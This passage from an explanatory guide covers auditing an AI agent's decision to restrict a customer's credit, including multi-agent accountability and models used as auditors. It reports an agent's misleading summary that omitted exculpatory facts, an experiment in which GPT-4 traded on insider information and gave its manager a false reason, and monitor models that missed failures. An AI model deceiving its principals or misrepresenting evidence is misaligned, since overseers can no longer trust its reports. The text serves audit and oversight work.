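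The retailer should look for affected customers in the same way, because many of them won't complain. The survey cites attacks on trading agents in which the median successful attack caused no loss, so a review prompted only by losses would miss most of them.

### Judging whether the decision was justified

A reliable record can still document a bad decision. Brömme lists what common types of evidence do and don't establish. A matching hash shows that the record hasn't changed since the system stored it, but not that its contents are true. A signature identifies the key used to sign, but doesn't show whether the signer had authority. A recorded approval shows that someone approved, but not that they understood the consequences or chose wisely. The list is a conceptual analysis, but it helps auditors avoid the common mistake of treating a log that passes every technical check as proof of a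 good decision.

The auditor needs a standard to judge against, starting with the policy in force on the day of the restriction. If the policy allowed restrictions only after considering the order history, the auditor can check whether the agent and the employee considered it. Even if they followed the policy, it may have been unreasonable, which is a question for the policy's owner.

Hindsight can distort the judgement in both directions. A decision made in January isn't careless just because the courier admits in March that it lost the parcel. But an entry such as "tracking data: not requested" shows that the retailer could have checked in January and didn't. The auditor should therefore list what was available at the time as well as what the agent used.

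False inputs are harder to detect. As Solozobov notes, a decision record accurately shows the inputs the system received, even if they were wrong or incomplete. If a delayed data feed left out the customer's last three successful orders, the record would correctly show the fraud service's score of 0.81, but the service would have calculated it from incomplete data. An auditor could find the problem only by comparing the record with the original order system.

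Sometimes nobody can observe whether the decision was right. Solozobov gives hiring, welfare and preventive policing as examples. An employer, for instance, never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Once the retailer restricts a customer's credit, it can't find out whether they would have paid. If a fixed threshold decides who loses credit, the auditor can look at customers just below it. If 98% of those with scores of 0.78 or 0.79 went on to pay, a score of 0.81 is probably a poor reason to expect non-payment. This comparison helps the auditor assess the threshold, but it can't show what this particular customer would have done.

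### When several agents or companies take part

Suppose the retailer divides the work among three agents. A complaints agent asks a risk agent to check for abuse. The risk agent gets the score from the outside fraud service and answers "high risk". A credit agent receives that answer and restricts the customer's credit. Solozobov describes three ways in which accountability breaks down in systems like this:

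- **Diffused decisions.** The complaints agent only asked for a check, the risk agent only gave an assessment, and the credit agent only acted on it. The restriction resulted from all three.
- **Fragmented evidence.** Each agent keeps its own log, perhaps with a different case number and format. One may delete its log before the others do.
- **Unclear responsibility.** The agent that coordinates the work has nominal authority but can't see how the others reached their results, while each of the others controls its own step without seeing the whole case.

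Solozobov cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" (2019) for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they couldn't have prevented. An employee who approved the restriction after seeing only "high risk" could easily be in this position.

Solozobov compares how many of the six groups of fields in a decision record each type of system supplies by design. Systems with fixed rules supply five, systems that combine rules with machine learning supply three, a machine learning model with a human reviewer supplies one, and teams of agents supply none.

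These ratings come from analysis rather than a test. The zero means that the evidence doesn't arise automatically, though someone might still be able to collect it. According to these ratings, adding rules to a model helps more than adding a reviewer, because rules leave explicit thresholds and reasons for referral. The retailer therefore has a reason to put a written rule between the fraud score and the restriction, even if an employee also reviews the case.

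#### Linking the pieces

The usual remedy for scattered logs is a shared trace identifier. The complaints agent gives the case a number, and every later request carries that number and the identifier of the request that led to it. An auditor can then collect the entries from all three agents and arrange them as a tree.

The tree shows who asked whom but not what each was allowed to do, so each handover also needs a record of the task, its limits, who authorised it and the result. Here, the head of consumer credit might authorise the credit agent to propose restrictions for suspected fraud, but let only an employee approve them. With these records, the auditor can trace the authority for a restriction back to a person.

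Code can check part of this chain when the handover happens. Shah and Kathrotia recommend checking that an agent never passes on more authority than it holds. Without that check, a complaints agent that isn't allowed to restrict credit could get the credit agent to do it.

Solozobov estimates that such links would make four of the six groups of fields partly available. The other two, the model's internal logic and the exact boundary between its possible decisions, would remain unavailable.

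#### When a supplier keeps its own log

An auditor may be unable to trace the part of a decision made outside the company. The retailer can record the request it sent to the fraud service, the score it got back, the time and the stated model version, but not which data the service used, which checks it ran or how reliable its scores are. Much like the bank in the SCHUFA case, the retailer can prove that it received a score of 0.81 but can't explain it.

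Solozobov notes that a company can't force an outside service to reveal these details and that the proposed links work fully only when every participant cooperates. The retailer has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can require the service to store the retailer's case number, keep the inputs and main factors for as long as customers can dispute a decision, and give an auditor access to them. If the service refuses, the retailer should record that limitation and rely less on the score.

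#### When responsibility has no neat answer

Even complete records from every participant may not settle who was responsible. Shah and Kathrotia cite *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), a mathematical analysis of teams of people and agents. It finds that once the team's combined autonomy passes a threshold and its members' actions form a feedback loop, no rule for attributing responsibility can meet four basic accountability requirements at once. More audits or oversight can't solve this unless they also restrict autonomy.

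A feedback loop could easily arise at the retailer. The agent might label customers as probable serial claimants partly because employees approved earlier restrictions, and employees might then approve new restrictions partly because of that label.

The result concerns a causal model, and nobody has shown that an ordinary refund process passes the threshold. Even if one does, someone can still be held liable. Some laws make a company pay for harm it caused even if nobody was at fault, and a company can name an owner for each type of decision in advance. Under the decision map, the head of consumer credit is accountable for wrong restrictions, even if no analysis can divide the blame among the agents and employees. The retailer can also break the loop by preventing the agent from using past approvals as evidence against a customer.

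### Models as auditors

No auditor can read 2,000 runs a day, so companies will want models to help. Ren and colleagues propose a method for auditing trading agents that would also suit the retailer. Ordinary software first collects the decision records, reruns selected decisions and compares the agent's records with those of outside parties, such as a broker or a payment service. A model then reads this material, builds a timeline and drafts findings. Each finding must cite the identifiers of the records that support it and state how strong each piece of evidence is. A person in internal audit checks the cited records and signs the findings.

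The auditing model can read the records but not change them. It should also come from a different model family than the agent, because two copies of one model may miss the same errors. The agent's own explanation counts as the weakest evidence. In one experiment cited in the survey, GPT-4 traded shares on an insider tip and usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade.

This design has not been tested. The survey suggests planting faults in old trading records and comparing how many affected decisions the model finds with how many the ordinary software finds alone. Another study it cites gives reason to expect mistakes. Models that monitored trading agents relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Without the names, a combined measure of misses and false alarms worsened by 8 to 18 points, and a simple trained detector did better than the models.

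Citations make a finding easier to check, but the finding can still be wrong. Code can confirm that a cited record exists and contains the stated amount. A person still has to judge whether the record supports the conclusion, especially when the model's finding is that one step caused another.

Brömme also points out that the auditing model itself needs checking, because a faulty or compromised one could produce a signed, well-formatted finding that misrepresents the evidence. Brömme recommends giving the auditor separate signing keys, recording which model and prompt it uses, and having people regularly check a sample of its findings against the original records. These measures reduce the problem, but they still depend on trusting the people and software that carry them out.

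### The complaint about the credit restriction

The auditor starts with the account system, which shows that the retailer restricted the customer's credit at 10:22 on the day of the refund. The matching entry in the decision log gives suspected fraud as the reason and names employee 31 in the consumer credit team as the approver. The employee saw the fraud score of 0.81, the plan and an account summary that mentioned "three earlier claims for missing parcels".

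The auditor follows a link from the summary to the account entries the agent had read. The entries show that the courier admitted losing all three parcels, which the summary left out. To test whether this omission affected the decision, the auditor reruns the stored case 20 times with the original summary and 20 times with the admission added, without carrying out any of the agent's actions. The agent proposes a restriction in 17 of the runs with the original summary and three of the runs with the admission added, so the omission probably caused the original decision.

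The restriction wasn't justified under the retailer's own policy, which requires the agent to consider the order history. The retailer had the relevant facts, but the agent removed the most important one before employee 31 saw the case. The employee could have opened the full account, but nothing in the review file gave them a reason to. The finding is therefore that the summary was the main cause and the design of the review file contributed. The head of consumer credit is accountable for correcting both.

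Only the fraud service's score of 0.81 cannot be explained, because the service deleted its inputs after 60 days. If the three earlier claims also raised the score, the same misunderstanding counted against the customer twice.

A model drafts the finding with the record numbers, and the auditor checks each one before signing. The retailer restores the credit and tells the customer that it wrongly treated three lost parcels as a sign of fraud. It then searches about 3,600 restrictions from the past three months for summaries that mention missing parcels but omit a courier's admission. The search finds 52 more customers, none of whom had complained.
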